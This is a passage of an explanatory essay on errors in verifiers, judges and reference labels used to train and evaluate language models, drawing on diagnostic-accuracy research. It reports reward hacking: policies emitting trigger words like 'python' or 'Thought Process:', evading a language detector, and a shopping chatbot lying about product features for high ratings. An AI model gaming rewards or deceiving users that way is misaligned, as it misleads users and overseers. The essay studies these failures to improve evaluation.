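| Language model on the same problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on responses that include artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

J affects the strength of the learning signal in training. Suppose a policy writes several responses to one prompt and a share s of them are correct. The verifier gives 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to the others, so the average reward is FPR + J × s. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares each response with its group's average. On average, a correct response scores J × (1 − s) above the group average and a wrong one scores J × s below it. The difference is J, so the language model in the table provides about half the learning signal of a perfect verifier.

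Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so training speed is not exactly proportional to J, but the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero when J is positive and grows until they dominate when J is negative. When J is 0, training pushes in neither direction. In the paper's model, a noisy verifier with a positive J slows learning but eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

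This result assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, as corrections for known error rates usually do. It also assumes that the policy sometimes produces a correct response and that training can run indefinitely without a drift penalty. With a drift penalty, training settles at a compromise that depends on J, so random errors can cause a permanent loss.

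Experiments broadly support the theory. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A seven-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% without the errors. With 50% reversed, where J is 0, it didn't learn. But a different model collapsed with 30% reversed, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

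### Why persistent errors need not average out

Pavlou and colleagues distinguish imprecision from bias in medical studies. Repeating a study averages out random errors, but a biased method is wrong in the same direction every time. Verifiers have both kinds of error, and the false positive rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong programs. The first errs at random, so any wrong program earns an average reward of 0.1, while a correct one that always passes earns 1. The second has a gap in its tests and always accepts the same wrong programs, so they earn as much as a correct one.

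If neither verifier rejects correct programs, both have a J of 0.9 before training. With the second verifier, the policy may learn during training to write the wrong programs that pass. If these grow to half its wrong responses, the FPR rises to 50% and J falls to 0.5, even though the verifier has not changed.

### When one word earned full reward

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested persistent errors by adding them to a perfect verifier. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached roughly 90% with the perfect verifier. The table shows the results with different errors.

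| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
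| Accepts any response containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% for the last two errors, compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier. The two errors had such different effects because a model that began with "Certainly" usually went on to solve the problem properly, while one that learned to mention Python wrote code it could not run and invented the output.

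Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain a trigger. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, because rewarding them reinforced responses that were worse than average. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually caused accuracy to stop rising too early. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training.

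The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by limiting it to one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

False negatives were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, one model switched to Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, although users might not want either habit. If a verifier rejects every answer on a topic, the policy can't avoid the error and has nothing to learn from.

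Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps mostly prevented accuracy from stalling. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### A trial with real test suites

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors, so their results don't show how much damage ordinary gaps in a test suite do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this in a preregistered trial in July 2026. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from the public benchmark MBPP. In one arm, a program earned reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The arms were otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps each.

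The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with the larger set. But on 292 held-out tasks, the model trained with the larger set was only 0.20 points better. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the model trained with the weaker, original tests was much better, when the two were about equal.

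Zhang then audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the larger set. Only about 48% were actually wrong (confidence interval 36% to 61%). The rest had failed for other reasons, such as timeouts, invalid inputs or faulty tests. The larger test set was the better reference standard, but it also had errors, and trusting it completely would have roughly doubled the estimated number of wrong programs that earned reward.

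Two other models, of 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results. An audit found that 63% and 45% of the programs counted as falsely rewarded were really wrong, and neither model lost much held-out performance. Zhang also did new 800-step training runs with both models and found no growth in the share of reward going to false positives, though the test would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points for the smaller model.

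The trial is good evidence that these gaps did little harm over this much training, but not that leaky tests are safe in general. Both arms of the main experiment improved by only about two to three points on held-out MBPP tasks, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce. The leading models are far larger and train for much longer, so they have more opportunity to find and repeat an error.

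### Why the same kind of error did different damage

The main difference is probably how easily a policy could reuse the error. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the word "python" earned reward on every sum, so each success made the policy more likely to use it on the next question. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task usually earns nothing on another. Zhang examined 55 wrong programs from the task that most often rewarded wrong programs, and all 55 were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training did not increase the share of rewarded programs that contained them.

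Real verifiers can also make errors that a policy can exploit repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which an LLM judge accepted responses that merely began with a phrase used to introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty responses.

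Developers can look for weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 responses per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured how many failed the larger set. This audit predicted fairly well where false rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks it identified as leaky, 46% of rewarded responses failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would have removed about half of these false rewards.

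An audit like this can find only the errors that the untrained model already makes. If the policy learns a new way to exploit the reward during training, developers will notice only if they test its latest responses. Comparing the reward with a more accurate check throughout training would reveal an error that is starting to spread.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

Many tasks, such as giving shopping advice, have no test suite, but people can judge the help they got better once they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that help users choose among three products whose features only the chatbot knows. If the user rates the conversation before buying, the chatbot can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks.

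Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating until after a simulated outcome. A language model plays the user, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. This simulated user compares two conversations only after the simulation shows whether the product meets the user's requirement. The chatbot then learns from these comparisons in the usual way.

Liang and colleagues scored the result by "true utility". A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A chatbot trained with a reward model based on immediate ratings averaged −0.71, even though the simulated users were almost always very satisfied. With hindsight ratings, the average rose to 0.18.

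They then tested two other chatbots on 200 people. Both had learned directly from simulated preferences, without a separate reward model. Each participant received a shopping requirement, talked to one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
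|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row resembles the radiologists' readings without CT. Participants liked the two chatbots equally until they learned the outcome, so adding more raters before then would not have shown which one gave better advice. This is direct evidence from an AI study that a later outcome can correct a human label, although the purchases were imaginary and the experimenters chose the requirements.

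Unlike a real outcome, a simulated one can be wrong about what would happen. In this shop, a table of product features shows whether a television has the required resolution. No such table exists for career advice or a medical decision, so the simulator would have to predict the result. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over several stages.

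They argue that an inaccurate simulator can still help, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims to the user. Their results support this. True utility was 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, slightly below the 0.18 with a much larger simulator.

But a simulator can still make the same mistake every time. If it always wrongly predicts that a certain brand will last ten years, the chatbot will earn reward for recommending that brand, however honestly it describes the product. Developers could look for such errors by following up some real users and comparing their outcomes with the simulator's predictions.

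## What happens when the label depends on the model being tested?

A reference standard needs to be independent of the index test, which is the test being evaluated. For example, following up real users can expose a simulator's mistakes because the simulator has no influence on what happens to those users. In two forms of incorporation bias, annotators see a reward model's score before they choose a label, or a benchmark takes its labels from a language model. In both cases, the model's mistakes can end up in the labels and then count as correct answers.

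### The X-ray that seemed to predict heart failure

In the BNP study, the two cardiologists who decided which patients had acute heart failure saw each patient's chest X-ray but not the BNP results. The investigators also reported how well other findings predicted heart failure, and the best clinical predictor was an enlarged heart on the X-ray. Kohn and colleagues point out that this result shows only how heavily the cardiologists relied on the X-ray. Their diagnoses were an independent reference standard for the BNP blood test but not for the X-ray.

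Incorporation bias usually makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. It is clearest when the test is part of the definition of the disease. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of how well troponin T, a protein in the blood, predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by raised troponin T. Catalog of Bias, an online guide to errors in research, gives the example of studies of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test that included the PSA result in the criteria for diagnosing prostate cancer.

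Kohn and colleagues also count a failure to blind expert reviewers as incorporation bias. The same problem arises when researchers take the treating doctor's final diagnosis as the truth, because the doctor has probably used the test. Such a study measures how well the test predicts doctors' diagnoses. Similarly, a developer who tests a safety classifier against the decisions of moderators who saw its warnings would measure how well the classifier predicts those decisions.

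### How much copying adds to a score

Suppose a reward model correctly accepts or rejects 70% of responses. An adjudicator who can see its verdicts copies them in 30% of cases and finds the truth in the rest. The model agrees with all the copied labels and with 70% of the others, so its measured accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%. If a is the model's true accuracy and c is the share of labels that the adjudicator copies, then

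measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

The labels are 91% accurate, which would satisfy most developers. But every wrong label repeats one of the model's own mistakes, so each one makes the model look more accurate than it is.

Copying raises weak models' scores the most. With the same adjudicator, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 93%, a gain of three points, compared with nine for the model that is right 70% of the time. If the adjudicator sees each model's verdicts when labelling that model's test set, the gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points to 14.

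A comparison is even less fair if the adjudicator sees only one model's verdicts. Suppose a rival is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the first model's. The rival agrees with 75% of the labels that the adjudicator worked out and 60% of those it copied from the first model, so it scores 70.5%. The first model scores 79% and looks much better than the rival, although it is right less often.

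Catalog of Bias warns that estimates of accuracy can also be too low. This could happen if adjudicators distrust the model and search harder for reasons to overrule it. Adjudicators probably defer to the model more often when checking a response takes much longer than accepting the model's verdict.

### Re-examining only the disagreements

A model can influence its own reference labels even if no annotator sees its verdicts. This happens in discrepancy analysis, the version of the tiebreaker procedure in which an expert reviews only the cases where the model under test and the existing label differ. This seems an efficient use of expert time, because at least one of the two must be wrong in each of those cases.

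Suppose a model and a set of initial labels are each right on 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no items, with independent errors. An expert correctly resolves every disagreement between them.

| Model and first label | Items | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | No review, label stays right |
| Model right, label wrong | 160 | Expert corrects the label |
| Model wrong, label right | 160 | Expert confirms the label |
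| Both wrong | 40 | No review, label stays wrong |

Before the review, the model agrees with 68% of the labels. Afterwards it agrees with 84%, because the expert sided with it 160 times. The model's true accuracy is 80%, so the original labels understated it by 12 points. The revised labels overstate it by four points because the 40 shared errors count as correct answers.

The review raised the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 96%, but this improvement can't be inferred from the model's score. An expert who tossed a coin for each disagreement would also side with the model about 160 times, so the model would again score about 84%, though the labels would still be only 80% accurate. The model's score can rise during such a review but can't fall, because the expert looks only at items where the model and the label disagree.

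Shared mistakes make the result more misleading. If the model and the first labels are both wrong on 120 items instead of 40, a perfect review of the disagreements gives the model a score of 92%, though it is still right only 80% of the time.

Researchers still use discrepancy analysis, although experts usually advise against it. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared a new test for respiratory viruses with an established one. When the two tests disagreed about any of four viruses in a sample, the investigators ran a third test and used the majority result as the reference label, so the new test's own result helped determine the label it was evaluated against.

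*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* uses the same information better. It reports further tests on samples with conflicting results, but calculates sensitivity and specificity from the original comparison. Readers can see why the tests disagreed, and the sensitivity and specificity figures leave out the further tests, which could only have raised them.

### An algorithm that outperformed the radiologists' reports

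Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, used discrepancy analysis to evaluate a commercial algorithm that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They ran it on CT scans from 3,316 patients and compared its output with the original radiology reports. When the two agreed, the shared answer became the reference label. Two reviewers separately examined the 95 scans where the algorithm and the report differed, and a third settled any disagreement between the reviewers. All three could see both the report and the algorithm's output.

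| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm against the reports alone (calculated from the published counts) | About 95% | About 98% |
| Algorithm against the reviewed labels | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Radiology reports against the reviewed labels | 91.6% | 99.7% |

Nobody re-read the other 3,221 scans. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that errors shared by the algorithm and the reports would not affect the comparison between them. They are right that shared errors would not change which one performs better, but the individual figures could change. If both had missed an embolism in 1% of the 2,588 scans they both called negative, the algorithm's sensitivity would be 93.4% and the reports' 88.4%, still about five points apart.

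The comparison depends on how the reviewers settled the disagreements. They sided with the algorithm in 69 cases and with the report in 25 (the published counts leave one case unexplained). If they tended to defer to the algorithm, its measured lead is too large. The two sensitivities would be equal if 37 of the 60 emboli that only the algorithm found were false alarms. That seems unlikely, but 46 of the 60 were in the small subsegmental arteries, where readers often disagree and doctors tend to diagnose too many clots. The algorithm was probably more sensitive than the reports, but a blinded review would have strengthened the evidence.

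### When the panel should see the test result

Blinding also has a drawback, because it withholds evidence. The epidemiologists Moons and Grobbee have argued that a panel may diagnose more accurately when it has more information, including the index test result.

Suppose half the cases are clear and half are unclear. A panel is right on 95% of the clear cases and 65% of the unclear ones, so its overall accuracy is 80%. The index test is right on 80% of each kind, and its errors are independent of the panel's. The panel can improve its labels by following the test whenever a case is unclear.

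| Panel | Share of labels that are right | Measured accuracy of the test (truly 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not see the test | 80% | 68% |
| Follows the test in unclear cases | 87.5% | 88.5% |

The panel that sees the test result produces better labels but overstates the test's accuracy. Blinding the panel removes this incorporation bias but leaves the panel's own errors, which lead it to understate accuracy because a correct test result counts as an error whenever the panel is wrong. Blinding is still better for comparing models, because the panel's mistakes don't systematically favour one model as long as all the models err independently of the panel.

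For a training label, accuracy matters more than independence, so it can make sense to show the panel a model's verdict. That model should add something that the reward model being trained lacks, because training a reward model on labels copied from its own verdicts only reinforces what it already does. The verdict is also more useful if it includes a claim the panel can check, such as "this citation does not exist".

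The same labels can therefore be good for training but bad for testing. In MDHJudgments, for instance, adjudicators found many overlooked errors partly because they read an LLM judge's objections, but testing the same judge against those labels overstates its accuracy.

### Benchmarks whose labels come from language models

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on how well they rank long, AI-written research reports. To create the labels, two LLM judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, first scored the reports against rubrics. The team grouped reports of similar length and quality into 331 pairs, triplets and quadruplets. Annotators with PhDs or in PhD programmes then ranked the reports in each group, and the team removed groups where the human assessment completely contradicted the AI scores.

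Removing these groups keeps some wrong labels out of the benchmark, but it also removes the clearest cases in which the LLM judges were wrong. A reward model that makes the same mistakes then loses no points for them.

Liu and colleagues discuss the risk of circularity. They note that people checked all the labels and that neither of the two main judges is among the 19 models tested. They add that conventional reward models, which they regard as unrelated to the judges, rank consistently across the benchmark's subsets. These safeguards are reasonable, but some of the tested models are close relatives of models that helped make the labels. GPT-4.1 itself scored some reports at an early stage, and K2-Thinking provided extra scores to check o3-mini's.

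GPT-4.1 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (88%) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (82%) scored highest on the 160 pairs. All three either helped make the labels or belong to the family of a model that did. This may be a coincidence. Gemini-2.5-Flash beat the next model, from the unrelated Qwen3 family, by a single pair, and both GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2-Instruct did worse than the Qwen3 models on triplets. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much a model's connection to the labels raised its score. One way to measure this would be to have people relabel a sample without seeing the AI scores, then check whether the related models lose more accuracy than the others.

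*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) checked whether its labels depended on the choice of judge. Four language models answered 100 expert-written questions about criminal law, using sets of retrieved passages that sometimes lacked the necessary evidence. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the 2,400 responses, and a fixed rule turned its labels into 1,220 preference pairs. Three other LLM judges then labelled the same responses. Pairs rebuilt from their labels kept the original winner 91.7% of the time and reversed it 1.2% of the time.

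Most of this agreement comes from pairs that were easy to judge. In 957 of the pairs, one response answered the question and the other declined to, and the judges preserved the winner in 99.8% of these. The published totals imply that they preserved it in only about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%), where the winner depended on whether an answer was faithful to the passages, correct or complete. Most of the rest probably became ties, because there were only 15 reversals in the whole dataset.

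Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among LLM judges can't replace validation by legal experts. Experts wrote the benchmark's questions and reference answers, which gives it some independent grounding. But a reward model could score well mainly by recognising when to decline, and its score on the finer legal distinctions would depend more on which judge supplied the labels.

### Judges that accept their own family's mistakes

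A label still depends on the model being tested if the judge is a different but closely related model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks with known answers and then judge their own and one another's solutions. Models were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it was their own or came from a model in the same family. Judges from other families also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the model they were judging.

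Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. In an invented example, two models each solve 60% of problems, and a judge accepts 90% of each model's correct solutions. If the judge accepts 30% of the first model's wrong solutions, 82% of the solutions it accepts from that model are correct, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the second model's wrong solutions, only 69% of the solutions it accepts are correct, a gain of nine points. A judge can therefore be much less useful for one model than for another even when it recognises both models' correct answers equally well.

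Training models to reason made the difference larger. In two Qwen families, it improved their ability to judge models from other families but made them less useful for checking themselves. One likely reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so the mistakes that remain are ones they have already missed at least once. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

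A judge can also be related to a model through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues call this preference leakage.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For each student in a pair, the researchers compared its win rate under the judge that wrote its training data with its average win rate under that judge and the one that wrote its opponent's training data. The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' relative increases over that average win rate.

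For example, suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate against the other's student. Each student then has a 60% win rate with its own judge and 40% with the other, for an average of 50%. Since 60% is 20% higher than 50%, the score is 20%.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 25.4% |
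| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.0% |

The scores in the table are from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The highest is 37.1%. If both judges favoured their students equally, that score would mean each gave its own student a win rate of about 69%. Scores on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, ranged from 1.4% to 19.8%.

The score measures only how differently two judges treat their students, so the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean either that those judges were fair or that they had the same bias. A high score doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the two may simply have different standards. Li and colleagues left human labels out of this experiment to isolate the effect.

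The bias grew with the share of a student's training data that came from the related model and was largest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn superficial features such as formatting, which the judge then scores highly. Developers who train a model on outputs from the same model they use as the judge may therefore see progress that a different judge would not confirm. Outsiders may be unable to detect this, because companies often do not disclose the sources of their training data.

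### Rewards from the policy's own vote

In test-time reinforcement learning, the labels depend entirely on the policy being trained. Developers train the policy on questions they don't have answers to. The policy responds to each question many times, its most common answer becomes the label, and the responses that match the label earn reward.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a majority-vote label can be wrong. A small sample may by chance favour an answer the policy doesn't usually give, which more samples can correct. Or the policy's usual answer may be wrong, and then more samples make the wrong label more likely. If a question has two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority of 101 responses is right only about 2% of the time. Without outside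 supervision, developers generally can't tell whether a strong majority is right.

Training then strengthens whichever answer won. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that rewarding agreement with the policy's most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 100%, even if it is wrong. Training is most likely to strengthen a wrong answer on difficult questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong far more often on harder questions.

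The reward can look accurate while this happens. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect, in which wrong answers correctly earn nothing because they differ from the wrong label. Suppose the right answer to a question is 7. Among ten responses, three say 5, one says 7, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The label is 5, so those six correctly earn nothing, and the reward is right for six of the ten responses. But only 5 earns a reward, so the policy learns to give that answer more often.

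Rewards from a vote can still improve a policy when its most common answer is usually right, because they teach it to avoid occasional mistakes. Wang and colleagues reduce the harm from unlucky samples by making smaller updates when the vote is divided. Their method matched or beat the strongest comparable method in 24 of 30 tests. It does not correct the policy when a clear majority of votes is wrong, because that requires information from outside the policy.

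*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds information from outside the policy by giving more weight to votes that pass a check with an external tool. A verifier trained on the policy's majority answers would not be an outside check, because it can inherit the majority's errors, a risk described in *TRUER*.

### Hiding the model's verdict

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output until the annotator has chosen a label. For reward labels, that means hiding the reward model's score, any AI-written critique and the name of the model that produced each response. Developers should also choose which items to review without using the model's scores, because reviewing only the items where the model and the label disagree, known as discrepancy analysis, creates bias even when the reviewers are blind.

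If seeing the model's verdict might improve the labels, annotators can record one judgement before they see it and another afterwards. The first label is better for testing that model, and the second may be better for training another model. As with a panel discussion, items with known answers can show whether changes between the two were corrections.

When annotators have to work from an AI draft or score, developers can measure how often they copy it. They could show annotators the same responses with a deliberately high or low score, chosen at random for each annotator. Suppose annotators accept 65% of responses when the score is high and 35% when it is low. The 30-point difference estimates the share of labels that follow the score. Under the simple copying model, a measured accuracy of 79% then corresponds to a true accuracy of (0.79 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 70%. This correction assumes that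 annotators copy right and wrong verdicts equally often, and that they label correctly when they don't copy.

### Asking a judge for its criteria first

An LLM judge has to see the response it is judging, but it can set its criteria first. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested this on about 1,300 records of AI agents using websites and desktop software. Ordinary LLM judges were too lenient and often invented reasons to approve failed attempts. In the two-step method, the judge first saw only the task and the initial screen and described what good performance would look like. It then read the full record and gave its verdict.

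| Judge | Failures detected, one step | Failures detected, two steps | Successes accepted, one step | Successes accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

All four judges detected more failures and accepted slightly fewer successes. Some of the successes they no longer accepted came from agents that bought the first product in a list without checking that it was the cheapest. The benchmark's own scripts had counted these as correct. The method also made the judge's feedback more useful. An agent that completed 45% of tasks in one web benchmark completed 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge and 54% with feedback from a two-step judge.

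The one-step results also show the limits of choosing a judge from another model family. GPT-4.1 missed 36% of the failures by agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and a specialised model called UI-TARS. A judge from another family avoids bias towards its own, but it can still accept too many failures from every model. Developers who choose a judge for its independence should check its training data as well as its name, and should still measure how often it detects known failures.

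### Checking some of the agreements

Re-examining a random sample of agreements can correct the main fault of discrepancy analysis. In the example with 1,000 items, the model and the first labels agree on 680. If an expert reviews a random 100 of these in addition to the 320 disagreements, about six of the 100 will be wrong, which suggests about 40 shared errors among the 680. Subtracting them lowers the model's estimated accuracy from 84% to the true figure of 80%, with a margin of error of about three points.

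The embolism study could have done the same. If blinded radiologists had re-read 300 random scans from the 2,588 that both the algorithm and the report classified as negative, and found no missed embolism, the true rate of shared misses among the 2,588 would probably be below 1%. The algorithm's sensitivity would then be at least about 93%, provided the reviewers had settled the 95 disagreements correctly.

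## What happens when only some outputs are checked, or are checked in different ways?

Re-reading a random sample of scans works because the algorithm's output doesn't affect which scans a radiologist sees again. Most checking isn't random. Doctors order a biopsy more often after a positive scan, and developers tend to review the outputs that a model has flagged. Even if every resulting label is correct, an accuracy figure based on those labels can be badly wrong, because the unchecked cases differ from the checked ones.

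### Only the children who had surgery

Partial verification bias arises when the index test's result affects which patients get the reference standard, and the study counts only those patients. Patients who test positive are usually more likely to be checked. The study then tends to leave out patients whose disease the test missed, which makes sensitivity look too high, and healthy patients who tested negative, which makes specificity look too low.

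Kohn and colleagues describe an extreme case, a study of whether pain in the lower right abdomen is a sign of appendicitis in children. The reference standard was an inflamed appendix seen at surgery, so the study included only the 1,366 children who had the operation. Children seldom had the operation without this pain, so the study left out most of the healthy children who would have tested negative. This made the pain seem useless as a sign. Its sensitivity was 96%, but its specificity was only 5%, meaning that 95% of the children in the study without appendicitis had the pain too.

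Some negative results are impossible to check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans that look for the spread of oesophageal cancer. Doctors can take a biopsy from a bright spot on the scan, but a clear scan doesn't show them where to take one.

### A reward model whose rejections mostly go unchecked

Suppose a reward model passes 500 of 1,000 responses and fails the other 500. Experts check every pass but only a random tenth of the fails.

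| | Good | Bad | Checked and good | Checked and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes the response | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Model fails the response | 150 | 350 | 15 | 35 |

The model passes 400 of the 550 good responses, a true sensitivity of 72.7%, and fails 350 of the 450 bad ones, a true specificity of 77.8%. Among the checked responses, it passes 400 of 415 good ones and fails 35 of 135 bad ones, so a developer who used only these would report a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 25.9%.

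Those two figures can't both be right. The sensitivity is 96.4% only if all 450 unchecked responses are bad, and the specificity is 25.9% only if all 450 are good.

The predictive values stay correct because the experts saw a fair sample of each group. In both the full set and the checked set, 80% of passes are good and 70% of fails are bad. Plain accuracy is the average of these two percentages, weighted by the number of passes and fails, so checking extra passes moves it towards 80%, here from 75% to 79%. It would fall if the model's fails were more reliable than its passes.

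The statisticians Begg and Greenes published a correction for this problem in 1983. It assumes that the unchecked fails resemble the checked ones. Since 30% of the checked fails were good, about 135 of the 450 unchecked ones should be good and the other 315 bad. Adding all 450 to the table restores the true sensitivity of 72.7% and specificity of 77.8%.

Counting each checked fail ten times gives the same answer. This method, called inverse probability weighting, weights each checked case by one divided by its probability of being checked. Passes were certain to be checked, so each has a weight of 1, while fails had a one-in-ten chance, so each checked fail has a weight of 10.

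### How many rejections to check

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because the sample is small. If 15 of the 50 fails that were checked are good, the share among all fails could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, so the sensitivity could be from about 65% to 81%.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues studied the same design for algorithms that search health records for a disease (*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, 2026). Reviewers read the charts of every patient the algorithm flags and of a random sample of the others. In simulations, uncorrected estimates overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38.1 points. Weighted estimates were almost unbiased.

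Tang and colleagues then tried the method on an algorithm that detects when breast cancer has returned. Reviewers had already read every chart, so the true sensitivity was known to be 63% for recurrences within three years. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients and estimated the sensitivity from each sample. The estimates averaged about 66%, but the middle 95% ranged from 45% to 87%.

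The sensitivity estimates varied so much because missed recurrences were rare. The published figures imply about 40 among 2,367 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 would contain only about two. A sample with two gives an estimated sensitivity of 64%, while a sample with one gives 78%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, another simulation study, found that standard corrections work poorly when there are few false negatives. Developers whose reward model seldom rejects a good response would have the same problem and would need to check many more fails.

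Reviewers could try to find more misses by concentrating on unflagged cases that look risky. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, this reduced the error of the estimates by about 4% when the risk score strongly predicted the misses. It did not consistently help in the cancer data, so a simple random sample is a reasonable default.

### When nobody records why a case was checked

The correction assumes that whether a case is checked depends only on recorded information, which in the simplest version is just the index test result. The tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats unchecked cases as missing data. The data are "missing at random" if the recorded information accounts for which cases were checked. If checking still depends on the true condition after accounting for that information, the data are "missing not at random", and simple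 weighting fails.

Selective checking is easy to correct for when the reasons for checking each output are recorded. Suppose the 500 fails in the example consist of 200 programs, 100 of them good, and 300 chat replies, 50 of them good. Experts check a random 20% of the programs and 10% of the replies. Weighting each checked program by five and each checked reply by ten gives the correct total of 150 good outputs among the fails. A developer who ignored the difference in checking rates would estimate 179 and report a sensitivity of 69% instead of 73%.

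When experts choose which outputs to check for reasons that aren't recorded, the estimates can be too high or too low. Suppose they check 50 fails but choose those they suspect the model got wrong, and 30 turn out to be good. Weighting by ten gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 67%. If they choose quick, obvious cases instead and only five are good, the same calculation gives 89% and 82%. The developer can't tell from the checked labels which happened.

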